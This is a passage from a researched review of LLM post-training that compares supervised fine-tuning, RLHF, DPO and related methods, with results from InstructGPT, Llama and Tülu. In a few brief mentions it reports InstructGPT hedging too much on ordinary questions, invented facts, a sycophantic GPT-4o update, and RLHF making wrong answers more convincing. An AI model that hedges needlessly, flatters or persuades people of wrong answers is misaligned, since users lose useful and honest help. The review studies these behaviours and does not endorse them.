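Models with the same accuracy on one attempt can differ greatly in coverage, the share of problems they solve at least once in many attempts. Suppose one model always solves the same 30% of problems, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. Both have 30% accuracy, but with 64 attempts per problem, the first still solves only 30% and the second solves nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning therefore has correct answers to reward on far more problems with the second model.

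The researchers therefore tested two other measures: the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, and the loss on held-out demonstrations. The table shows how well each predicted the final ranking of models trained for different lengths of time or on different numbers of examples. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Measure after supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
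|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Success within 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Held-out loss is useful only for comparing models trained on similar demonstrations. Success within 64 attempts also worked for choosing between different sets of demonstrations, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

InstructGPT's answers also improved over 16 epochs of supervised training, even though its validation loss rose. In the mathematics experiments, a rising validation loss came with better answers at first, but it predicted smaller gains from reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues did not test DPO or a learned reward model, so this finding may not hold for training on human comparisons.

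#### Other evidence on duration

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, studied on-policy distillation as the second stage. In this method, a stronger model corrects the student's own answers token by token, without comparisons or verifiable rewards. Distillation brought the student to 30.9% accuracy when it followed 25 steps of supervised training, and to between 35.1% and 35.4% when it followed 75 to 150 steps. Longer supervised training hardly helped. The best point to stop supervised training was close to where the validation loss first levelled off.

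A student model that started out more accurate did not always learn more from distillation. Another student, first trained with verifiable rewards, fell from 38.5% to 28.4% during distillation. *PriFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. A variant of supervised fine-tuning called DFT produced a better starting model than the standard method did, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning.

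DPO may benefit from a longer supervised stage. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained models to find security flaws in code, using language models to judge their reasoning. More epochs of supervised training consistently helped DPO, but too many limited the gains from GRPO, probably because only GRPO relies on the model to sample varied answers. The study covered one specialized task, and no human annotators compared the answers, so it doesn't establish a general rule for DPO.

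### Combining the two losses in ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2024, imitates the better answer and learns from the comparison at the same time. With w as the winning answer, l as the losing one and |w| as the winner's length in tokens, Li, Yu and Wang give an objective equivalent to minimizing

loss = −(1/|w|) log p(w) − λ log σ(log odds(w) − log odds(l))

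where odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)). The first term is the supervised loss, averaged over tokens. The second is smaller when the winner's odds are higher than the loser's, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the winner and loser are single tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Raising the winner's probability to 0.3 reduces the first term from 1.61 to 1.20, regardless of which answers become less likely. The second term, before weighting by λ, falls from 1.95 to 1.50 if the extra probability comes from other answers, and to 1.20 if it comes from the loser. The second term therefore favors taking probability from the losing answer in particular.

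ORPO needs neither a reward model nor a separate SFT model as a reference, so it uses less memory than DPO. But each training example needs a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the preferred answer also serves as the demonstration. So a developer who has excellent demonstrations for some prompts and comparisons of mediocre answers for others can't put both directly into this loss.

An earlier supervised stage can still help when the losses are merged. In the experiments on security flaws, ORPO also benefited from more supervised training beforehand. GRPO did better than both ORPO and DPO.

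### Learning one reward from both kinds of data

Demonstrations also contain information about what people want, so another approach is to use them to train the reward model as well as the policy. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, developed an algorithm that estimates the reward from demonstrations and human feedback together and trains a policy to maximize it. They proved a guarantee on the algorithm's performance after a finite number of steps.

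In tests on language models and simulated robots, it outperformed existing methods by large margins, especially when one kind of data was much scarcer than the other. This makes sense if each kind can make up for gaps in the other, in which case the advantage should be smaller when both are plentiful.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, train one reward model on both demonstrations and comparisons. The model is trained to score good demonstrations above the agent's own behaviour and bad ones below it. Their method, LEOPARD, outperformed learning a reward from demonstrations first and then adjusting it with comparisons. They tested it on four simulated control tasks with artificial feedback, so the result may not apply to language models.

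The rule also becomes wrong once the agent is better than its demonstrators, as the automatic labels in Breakout suggest. An assistant could reach that point fairly early. Crowdworkers preferred the responses of Anthropic's 2022 model to those of professional writers slightly more than half the time. A joint method for language models therefore needs to give weak demonstrations less weight as the policy improves.

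### Forgetting between stages

During the second stage, a model may lose some of what it learned in the first. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that this makes training in sequence worse than training on both kinds of data together.

An example with one adjustable weight, w, shows the problem. Suppose the supervised loss is (w − 1)² and the comparison loss is (w + 1)². Training on the first moves w to 1, and training on the second then moves it to −1, where the average of the two losses is 2. Training on both together would move w to 0, where the average is 1. Training longer in each stage doesn't help, because w then ends even closer to −1.

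Fernando and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified language model. For some data sets, sequential training stays a fixed distance from the best compromise, however long each stage lasts. But their theorem covers DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning, the reverse of the usual order. It also shows only that such data sets exist, so developers may not encounter the problem with their own.

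The researchers argue that a KL penalty may not prevent forgetting, because the prompts in the comparison data differ from those in the demonstrations. This fits InstructGPT's results, where a stronger penalty was not enough to prevent it.

#### Alternating between the losses

The researchers propose two ways to train on both kinds of data without computing both losses at every step. ALRIGHT randomly picks a batch of demonstrations or comparisons at each step, with fixed probabilities. They prove that ALRIGHT approaches the best compromise in the simplified model as training continues. MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss is further from its minimum, after weighting the two.

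Both methods were tested on Llama 3 8B. The demonstrations were instructions answered by GPT-4, and the comparisons came from a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The table shows the results with equal weight on both kinds of data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to those in the HH-RLHF test data.

| Training | MMLU | Win rate |
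|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| Both losses at every step | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7% | 85.8% |
| MAXRIGHT | 73.4% | 86.1% |

Joint training greatly improved the win rate but made little difference to MMLU scores. Computing both losses at every step increased running time by up to 58%, while the alternating methods increased it only slightly.

These figures are weaker evidence against the usual order than they appear. In the researchers' experiments with a smaller model, DPO came first, and the final model favoured the supervised loss even after five times as much training on comparisons. A model trained on demonstrations last is likely to lose some of what it learned from comparisons, while the usual order risks losing what it learned from demonstrations.

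#### How much models forget in longer pipelines

In *ACLArena*, how much the model forgot depended on what it was trained on next. The researchers trained one model on mathematics, then searching, online shopping and following instructions, without using human comparisons. The table shows its accuracy on AIME 2026 and on Natural Questions, a test of answering questions through search.

| After training on | AIME 2026 | Natural Questions |
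|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.8% | 22.0% |
| Searching | 23.3% | 45.2% |
| Online shopping | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| Following instructions | 10.2% | 33.5% |

Training on search did little harm to mathematics performance, but training on shopping erased most of the gains in both mathematics and search. The last stage recovered some of those gains, although it included no training on either skill. So a later stage does not always cause severe forgetting, and it can restore some of a lost ability.

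The researchers also found that supervised fine-tuning changed the model more broadly, whereas reinforcement learning made smaller changes that kept the model close to its existing behaviour. This is a reason to do supervised fine-tuning first, since a broad change at the end could undo more of the earlier training.

Another possible remedy is to average the weights of the models from before and after the second stage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes earlier work that used this method to balance alignment against forgetting, but reports that merging two models did not reduce forgetting in its own experiments.

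### Why developers keep the stages apart

A practical reason for separate stages is that comparisons are most useful when they involve the current model's answers, so the SFT model has to exist before annotators can judge those answers. Joint training therefore works better with existing comparisons than with newly collected ones.

Separate stages also let developers reuse one SFT model in experiments with different reward models, values of β or algorithms. With a combined loss, each change could mean repeating the supervised training. A separate SFT model also makes it easier to tell which stage caused a problem, although Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues note that a disappointing result after reinforcement learning may still come from a poor starting model.

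The evidence for merging is still limited. The language-model experiments by Fernando and colleagues used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues consider joint methods promising but note that questions about their stability and data requirements remain open. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* reports gains from several joint objectives, but describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the usual way to get the best results when a reliable reward model is available.

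Developers can partly merge the stages by starting with a short supervised stage, collecting comparisons of the resulting model's answers, and keeping some demonstrations in the training data afterwards. The Atari agents learned in much this way, and InstructGPT's training similarly mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning.

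## What each stage contributes

A common summary is that supervised fine-tuning makes good behaviour available and comparisons teach the model to choose it more often. In the earlier example with three answers, the comparison stage could raise the probability of the excellent answer from 1% to 59% only because the SFT model already gave that answer some of the time.

In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first role "effective support expansion" and the second "policy reshaping". They mostly assign DPO on a fixed set of comparisons to reshaping, but they think supervised fine-tuning can play either role. For instance, GPT-3 already answered the question about a piece of code half the time, so demonstrations of similar questions would mainly make it do so more often. Demonstrations from a stronger model, however, may contain methods that the base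 model would almost never try.

The difference between the roles is also a matter of degree. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete about 0.1% of its attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, it will complete about 11%. The model could already produce each step before this training, but it rarely produced the whole solution. Reinforcement learning can bring about such a change if it rewards partial progress.

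### The 2020 summarization results

Stiennon and colleagues measured each model by how often people preferred its summary to the one the Reddit user had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times larger won 43%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that people would prefer the small model's summary to the large one's about 67% of the time.

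The supervised model did slightly worse than the people it imitated, while the model trained with comparisons did better than they did. A larger version with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, winning roughly 70% of the time.

Some of this advantage came from length. The models trained with comparisons wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered the win rates by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and a supervised model of the same size.

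Annotators also rated the summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger model scored higher than the supervised one on all four, with the biggest gain in coverage, where extra length should help. It received the top overall mark for 45% of its summaries, about twice as often as the supervised model or the Reddit users.

The study had no baseline trained on equally costly, high-quality demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons. Such a baseline might have closed part of the gap, because it would have had better summaries to imitate. Raghavendra and colleagues' budget experiments give some indirect support for comparisons, but they used different data and can't show how that baseline would have performed.

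### InstructGPT's ladder

Ouyang and colleagues compared four kinds of model on customers' prompts. GPT-3 did worst. A carefully chosen opening prompt improved it, supervised fine-tuning improved it further, and RLHF gave the best results. The table shows how often annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other models of the same size.

| Other model | InstructGPT preferred |
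|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| SFT model | 73% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

InstructGPT's win rates against prompted GPT-3 and against the SFT model are too close to show which of the latter two is better, but the researchers' other comparisons put the SFT model ahead. Annotators even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

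The test prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model in the table for 16 epochs on demonstrations, but they started RLHF from a different model, trained for only two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in. The gap between the SFT model and InstructGPT therefore only approximately measures what the comparison stage added.

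Both stages used little computing power relative to pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, so the two stages together added less than 2%. OpenAI gave this as a reason to think that the two stages mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had.

#### Which model invented fewer facts?

Preference rates do not show what changed at each stage. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it published four measures that are more specific, each averaged over models of different sizes. Lower scores are better on the measures of invented facts and toxicity.

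| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Answers containing invented facts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Toxicity score | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

The supervised stage brought most of the improvement in appropriateness and toxicity, but the TruthfulQA score rose only in the RLHF model. The SFT model invented facts least often. InstructGPT's rate was 17.2%, more than twice as high, and the InstructGPT paper puts it higher still, at 21%.

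The two measures of truthfulness test different things. TruthfulQA consists of general questions that people often answer wrongly. The measure of invented facts covers tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from that text. A model can therefore improve on TruthfulQA while inventing more facts in these tasks.

OpenAI did not explain the increase in invented facts. The annotators may have contributed to it, because they put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled the training data. They could therefore have preferred a detailed answer with one invented fact to a shorter answer with none.

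Length could also affect the measure itself, because it counts answers that contain an invention, not the invented statements in them. If each statement has a 2% chance of being invented, an answer with four statements has a 7.8% chance of containing an invention, and one with nine has a 16.6% chance. Two models that are equally careful with each statement could therefore get very different scores if one writes longer answers.

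Some evidence suggests that the SFT model wrote unusually little. In a separate test where models continued potentially offensive text, people rated its continuations the least toxic but also the least plausible, and they liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model often gave very short or degenerate answers. This may also partly explain its low rate of invented facts.

The comparison stage probably taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed several possibilities. The researchers had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

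### Why comparisons can improve on the demonstrators

An SFT model that fits its demonstrations perfectly gives good answers as often as the demonstrators did. Comparisons can improve on this because annotators only have to recognise a better answer, which may be easier than writing one.

Suppose a share p of the model's answers are good. People compare pairs of answers and, when exactly one is good, pick it with probability q. If developers then train the model to reproduce the winners, the new share of good answers is

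p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

If 30% of the model's answers are good at the start and the judges are right 84% of the time, one round of comparisons raises the share of good answers to 44%, a second to 61% and a third to 77%. This happens even though nobody has written a better answer for the model to copy.

Training on human comparisons requires some good answers to start from and judges who pick the better answer with a probability, q, above 0.5. At 0.5, the judges are guessing and the model doesn't improve. Below 0.5, each round makes the model worse. In practice, q may fall as the answers improve.

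Rejected answers add information that demonstrations leave out. In the moon example, the supervised loss does not distinguish "dusty" from "green", but a comparison in which "grey" beats "green" identifies "green" as an error. If the model being trained wrote both answers, this is also an error it actually makes, and one a skilled demonstrator might never think to address. This may help explain why DPO on pairs of weak answers worked in the delta learning experiments.

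#### Evidence from the summarization models

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a supervised model's probabilities could predict which summaries people would prefer. When both summaries came from a model trained with human feedback, people preferred the one with the higher probability at most half the time. Making the supervised model larger did not reliably help. The reward models picked the preferred summary about 62% of the time, so they had learned something about quality from the comparisons that the supervised model had not learned from imitation.

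The reward models were also sensitive to small differences in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did or said something, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

The writers and judges in these studies were different people, so the results do not show that any one group is better at judging than writing. Reddit users wrote the summaries, and trained annotators judged them. In Anthropic's 2022 study, professional writers supplied the answers for comparison, and crowdworkers did the judging. A direct test would have one group do both tasks with the same time and training.

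Judging can also be hard, as in the experiments where RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. For such tasks, q may be close to 0.5 or lower.

#### Why use a separate reward model?

Even if comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, it is not obvious why a reward model and reinforcement learning should extract more from them than training on them directly. Gokul Swamy and colleagues examined this question in 2025.

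A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. The policy's new answers add none, because the reward model scores them and no person sees them. If the reward model and the policy are equally flexible, PPO, which uses a reward model, and DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, should in theory lead to the same result. On this argument, training a separate reward model can only lose information.

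One proposed explanation is that a good answer is often easier to check than to generate. The rule for scoring answers may then be much simpler than a policy that produces good ones, and so take fewer comparisons to learn. Reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that do well under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all the policies the model could represent.

A rough calculation shows how this could save data. Picking one of a thousand possible scoring rules takes about 10 bits of information, while picking one of a billion possible policies takes about 30. If each comparison provides 0.36 bits, as in the earlier estimate, picking the rule takes at least 28 comparisons and picking the policy takes at least 83. The developer still has to find a policy that scores well under the chosen rule, but that takes computing power rather than more human judgements.

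If this account is right, the advantage should shrink when comparisons are plentiful or when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Lanchantin and colleagues found a large benefit from on-policy data, which is consistent with this account, but new answers could also help for other reasons, such as exposing the model's current mistakes.

### How well each stage carries over to new inputs

Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit models on news articles without further training. The models trained with comparisons clearly outperformed those with only supervised training on Reddit posts. The larger of the models trained with comparisons did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, even though it wrote summaries about half as long.

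The reference news summaries were not very good, however. Annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. Nearly matching those summaries is therefore a modest achievement, although their quality doesn't explain why supervised training on Reddit transferred less well.

The reward model also transferred to news summaries, agreeing with annotators on 66.5% of comparisons, almost the same as the 66.9% agreement between annotators. Much of what makes a good summary of a Reddit post, such as saying who did what, also makes a good summary of a news story. By contrast, a supervised model may also learn the particular style of Reddit posts.

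In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared the stages on summarization and instruction following. RLHF generalized to new inputs better than supervised fine-tuning did, especially when those inputs differed greatly from the training data. It also made the answers less varied.

InstructGPT handled some requests that were rare in its training. More than 96% of its training prompts were in English, but when Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French. GPT-3 replied with more story prompts. However, InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. Since InstructGPT had been through both stages, these examples can't show which stage was responsible.

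InstructGPT handled other unfamiliar prompts less well. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories but added that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers think this was because few training prompts had false premises. Comparisons of answers to such prompts would probably have helped.

Later results depend on the task and the reward. In the *RECIPE* experiments on planning, reinforcement learning also carried over better to new data than supervised fine-tuning did, but it used an automatic reward instead of human comparisons. When researchers trained models on opinions, supervised fine-tuning affected answers to new questions at least as much as the later methods did.

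### Which stage sets a model's expressed values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that supervised fine-tuning usually has more influence than human comparisons on which opinions a model expresses. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning does more than make behaviours available for comparisons to select.

Researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and repeated the questions throughout training. The models gave five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

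The choice of demonstrations had a quick and sometimes large effect. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

These differences match the training data. Of the examples on related topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both data sets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also learned from them what stance to take.

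#### Ordinary comparisons and opposing ones

The researchers then trained the SFT models on two popular sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that this caused little or no change in the models' values. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
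| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Some of these changes are not small. SimPO's effect on answers about climate change was larger than Alpaca's effect on answers about immigration. The probability of a neutral answer also fell in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. Comparisons may therefore change values less than demonstrations do on average, but they sometimes change them too.

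Bhatia and colleagues think the effect was limited because the better and worse answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one stance or the other.

On immigration, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53 when the comparisons favoured support. When they favoured opposition, which the SFT model rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only partly towards that stance. One would expect this if training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises a stance's probability from 50% to 91%, but from 5% to only 34%.

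SimPO raised support by 0.15, while PPO changed it by no more than 0.02. PPO had more effect with a weaker KL penalty, so the penalty had probably kept the model's values close to the SFT model's.

Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis in which Josh Engels and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini. But OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o suggests that later rewards can also change a model's behaviour quickly.

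#### The October 2026 study of five training paths

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of opinions in the data. They took survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. They built training sets in which the share of one group's answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

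Researchers trained base versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along five paths that all started with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO or both in either order. In most runs the earlier stages used a balanced mixture, so only the last stage favoured one group.

If 70% of the data came from Democrats and 85% of the model's answers matched theirs, the model amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table shows this figure averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups, for mixtures between 10% and 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points. A negative figure means the model's answers were less one-sided than the data.

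| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions like those in training, most paths turned a moderate majority in the data into a much larger one in the answers. This may be partly because the researchers recorded only the model's most probable answer to each question, so an option with a probability of 70% would be recorded every time. But the models still amplified the imbalance when the researchers used the full probabilities.

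The low figure for DPO followed by GRPO probably has a different cause. DPO had made the models very confident, so the eight answers GRPO sampled for each question were often the same, which gave the models little to learn from. Amplification also mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer.

Here, comparisons shaped values about as strongly as demonstrations did. This differs from Bhatia and colleagues' results on ordinary comparisons, but the data also differed. Every DPO pair set one group's answer against the other's, much like the artificial pairs of supportive and opposing answers in Bhatia and colleagues' work. The starting models were also nearly neutral, so DPO did not have to overcome an existing preference.

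#### Changing values that a model already has

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. The copies ranged from agreeing with Republicans on every question to agreeing with Democrats on 99%. The researchers then trained each copy further to see whether this could remove a preference.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every copy to an even split when the new data were roughly balanced, with 40% to 60% from each group. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started. It needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reverse an extreme preference. When the training path included GRPO, some copies never reached an even split with any mixture the researchers used.

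This supports the view that preferences from the supervised stage can persist through later ones. But the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 40 times higher than for DPO and GRPO. Although lower rates are common for those methods, they make it harder for the later stages to undo the effects of the first. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens under these settings than of what each type of data can do.

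The first stage could also have effects that did not show in a model's ordinary answers. The researchers took models that agreed with Democrats after two stages and tried to push them towards Republican answers in several ways. The table shows the share of the models' Democratic answers that switched.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt telling the model to switch | Last update scaled down | Training on Republican answers |
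|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models that had started out Republican resisted the prompt but often switched when the researchers changed their weights. Scaling down the last update moves a model back towards its first stage, so the 59% is not surprising. Further training gives better evidence of a lasting effect. After three stages, further training switched 83% of answers from models that had started out Republican, compared with 28% for those that had been Democratic throughout.

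Demonstrations can also pass on values without mentioning them. Liu and colleagues had models with known political, educational or religious leanings answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, then fine-tuned smaller student models on the answers. The student models shifted towards their teachers' opinions in every reported combination of training path, type of group, student model and test.

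## How published pipelines are put together

Most developers still train on demonstrations first, but they now repeat the stages, add new ones and leave most of the writing and judging to language models. Five detailed accounts show how this happened. Meta published *Llama 2*, by Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The Allen Institute for AI published *Tülu 3*, by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), and *Olmo 3* (2025), both with their training data. *Rufus-Air*, by Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), comes from Amazon.

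| Model | Order of training | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Source of judgements | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | SFT, then rejection sampling, with PPO added later | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | People | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 | SFT, then DPO | Only percentages published | Only percentages published | People; models and code tests filtered the demonstrations | 6 |
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT, DPO, verifiable rewards | 939,344 | 334,302 | GPT-4o; automatic checks | 1 |
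| Olmo 3 Think 32B | SFT, DPO, mostly verifiable rewards | 2,253,916 | 200,000 | No judge for the pairs; automatic checks and a model judge in the last stage | 1 |
| Rufus-Air | SFT, six stages of reinforcement learning, RLHF | 9,014,929 | None collected | Automatic checks, model judges and an existing reward model | 1 |

Llama 2's training data had about 51 comparisons for every demonstration, while Olmo 3 Think's had about 11 demonstrations for every comparison. People wrote Llama 2's demonstrations, but models wrote nearly all of Olmo 3's, which made it affordable to produce millions of them.

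### Llama 2

Meta began Llama 2's supervised stage with public instruction data. Many of the examples were poor or too similar to one another, particularly for dialogue. Results improved notably when Meta replaced millions of them with several thousand better ones from its own vendors. Differences in quality between vendors also markedly affected the trained model.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 at 27,540. Touvron and colleagues had compared 180 of the annotators' answers with the SFT model's and found that the model's were often as good. More demonstrations of the same quality would probably have improved the model little, so the team shifted more of the annotators' effort to comparisons.

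For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, and recorded which was better and by how much. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks because an answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb. Touvron and colleagues trained a reward model for each. In PPO, they used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

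The helpfulness model matched annotators' choices on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. Its accuracy was 80.7% when the annotator rated one answer significantly better, but 54.7% when the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure.

#### Five versions and the loss of rhyme

Meta's annotators delivered new comparisons every week. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's answers to keep the reward model accurate. It also sampled answers from the previous version, so the comparisons also showed whether the new version was better, without a separate evaluation.

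Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version, and after that they also ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced. They generated answers for rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model, and trained the smaller models on the best of those answers.

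The third version of Llama 2-Chat, trained only on the best answers from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. With this method, a skill carries over only if the previous model's answers still show it and the reward model scores those answers highly. Touvron and colleagues fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, though they give no figures for the improvement.

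In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2-Chat model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time, tied 31.5% of the time, and lost about 32.5% of the time. The prompts didn't include coding or reasoning.

### Llama 3: turning comparisons into demonstrations

For Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta used six rounds and replaced PPO with DPO. In its tests, DPO needed less computing power for large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions. Each round went roughly as follows:

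1. Annotators talked to several models and chose the better of two answers at each turn. For some prompts they also edited the chosen answer, or told the model how to improve it.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. An edited answer ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one.
3. For each of the annotators' prompts, one of the best current models wrote 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best.
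4. Meta fine-tuned the base model on these answers, on other model-written demonstrations and on a small amount of human-written data.
5. It then ran DPO, mostly on the newest comparisons.

The third step uses comparisons to produce new demonstrations. Suppose the model explains something excellently one time in ten. If the reward model always ranks excellent answers above the rest, the highest-ranked answer from 20 attempts will be excellent 88% of the time. The next model learns from this answer, which the previous model rarely gave and no annotator had to write. Human judgements therefore influence both the supervised stage and DPO.

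For both reward-model training and DPO, Meta left out pairs of responses that annotators had judged nearly equal. As the models improved, it asked annotators for more complex prompts in areas where the models were still weak.

Meta made two changes to the DPO loss for Llama 3. It excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so the standard loss pushes their probability up and down at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that this is why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta also added the supervised loss on the winning answer, with a weight of 0.2, to stop that answer from becoming less likely.

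#### Automatic checks as filters

Meta used automatic checks to filter demonstrations. Training its 405-billion-parameter model on code the model had written didn't help and could make it worse. Meta therefore had the model write a program and tests for it, then ran both. If a check failed, the model was given the error and tried again. Only conversations that ended with every check passing went into the training data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but later corrected. This process produced about a million of the more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples.

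Filtering training data too strictly can make a model perform worse. Meta used an earlier Llama 3 model to grade the correctness and style of code that could not easily be run, and at first kept only answers with full marks. Benchmark results got worse because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

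Models can also learn unwanted patterns from model-written data. Meta used simple rules to reduce the excess emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in data from early rounds. People still supplied prompts, comparisons and edits, but they wrote few of the demonstrations. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual data, for example.

### Tülu 3: AI judges and verifiable rewards

Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base models and replaces Meta's human comparisons with AI feedback. It also adds a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

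Expert workers had written 9,500 of the demonstrations for a public data set called No Robots, and volunteers had contributed 7,132 through Open Assistant. Another 100,000 came from real conversations with GPT-4. GPT-4o wrote the prompts themselves for about 285,000 others, or 30% of the total. To vary these prompts, Lambert and colleagues gave it one of about 250,000 short descriptions of people each time, such as a researcher who works on neural networks, and asked for a problem to match.

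For the comparisons, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following the instructions. The answer with the highest average became the winner, and the researchers picked the loser at random from the answers with lower averages. Some of the answers came from the Tülu 3 SFT model, and including them gave better results than using only other models' answers.

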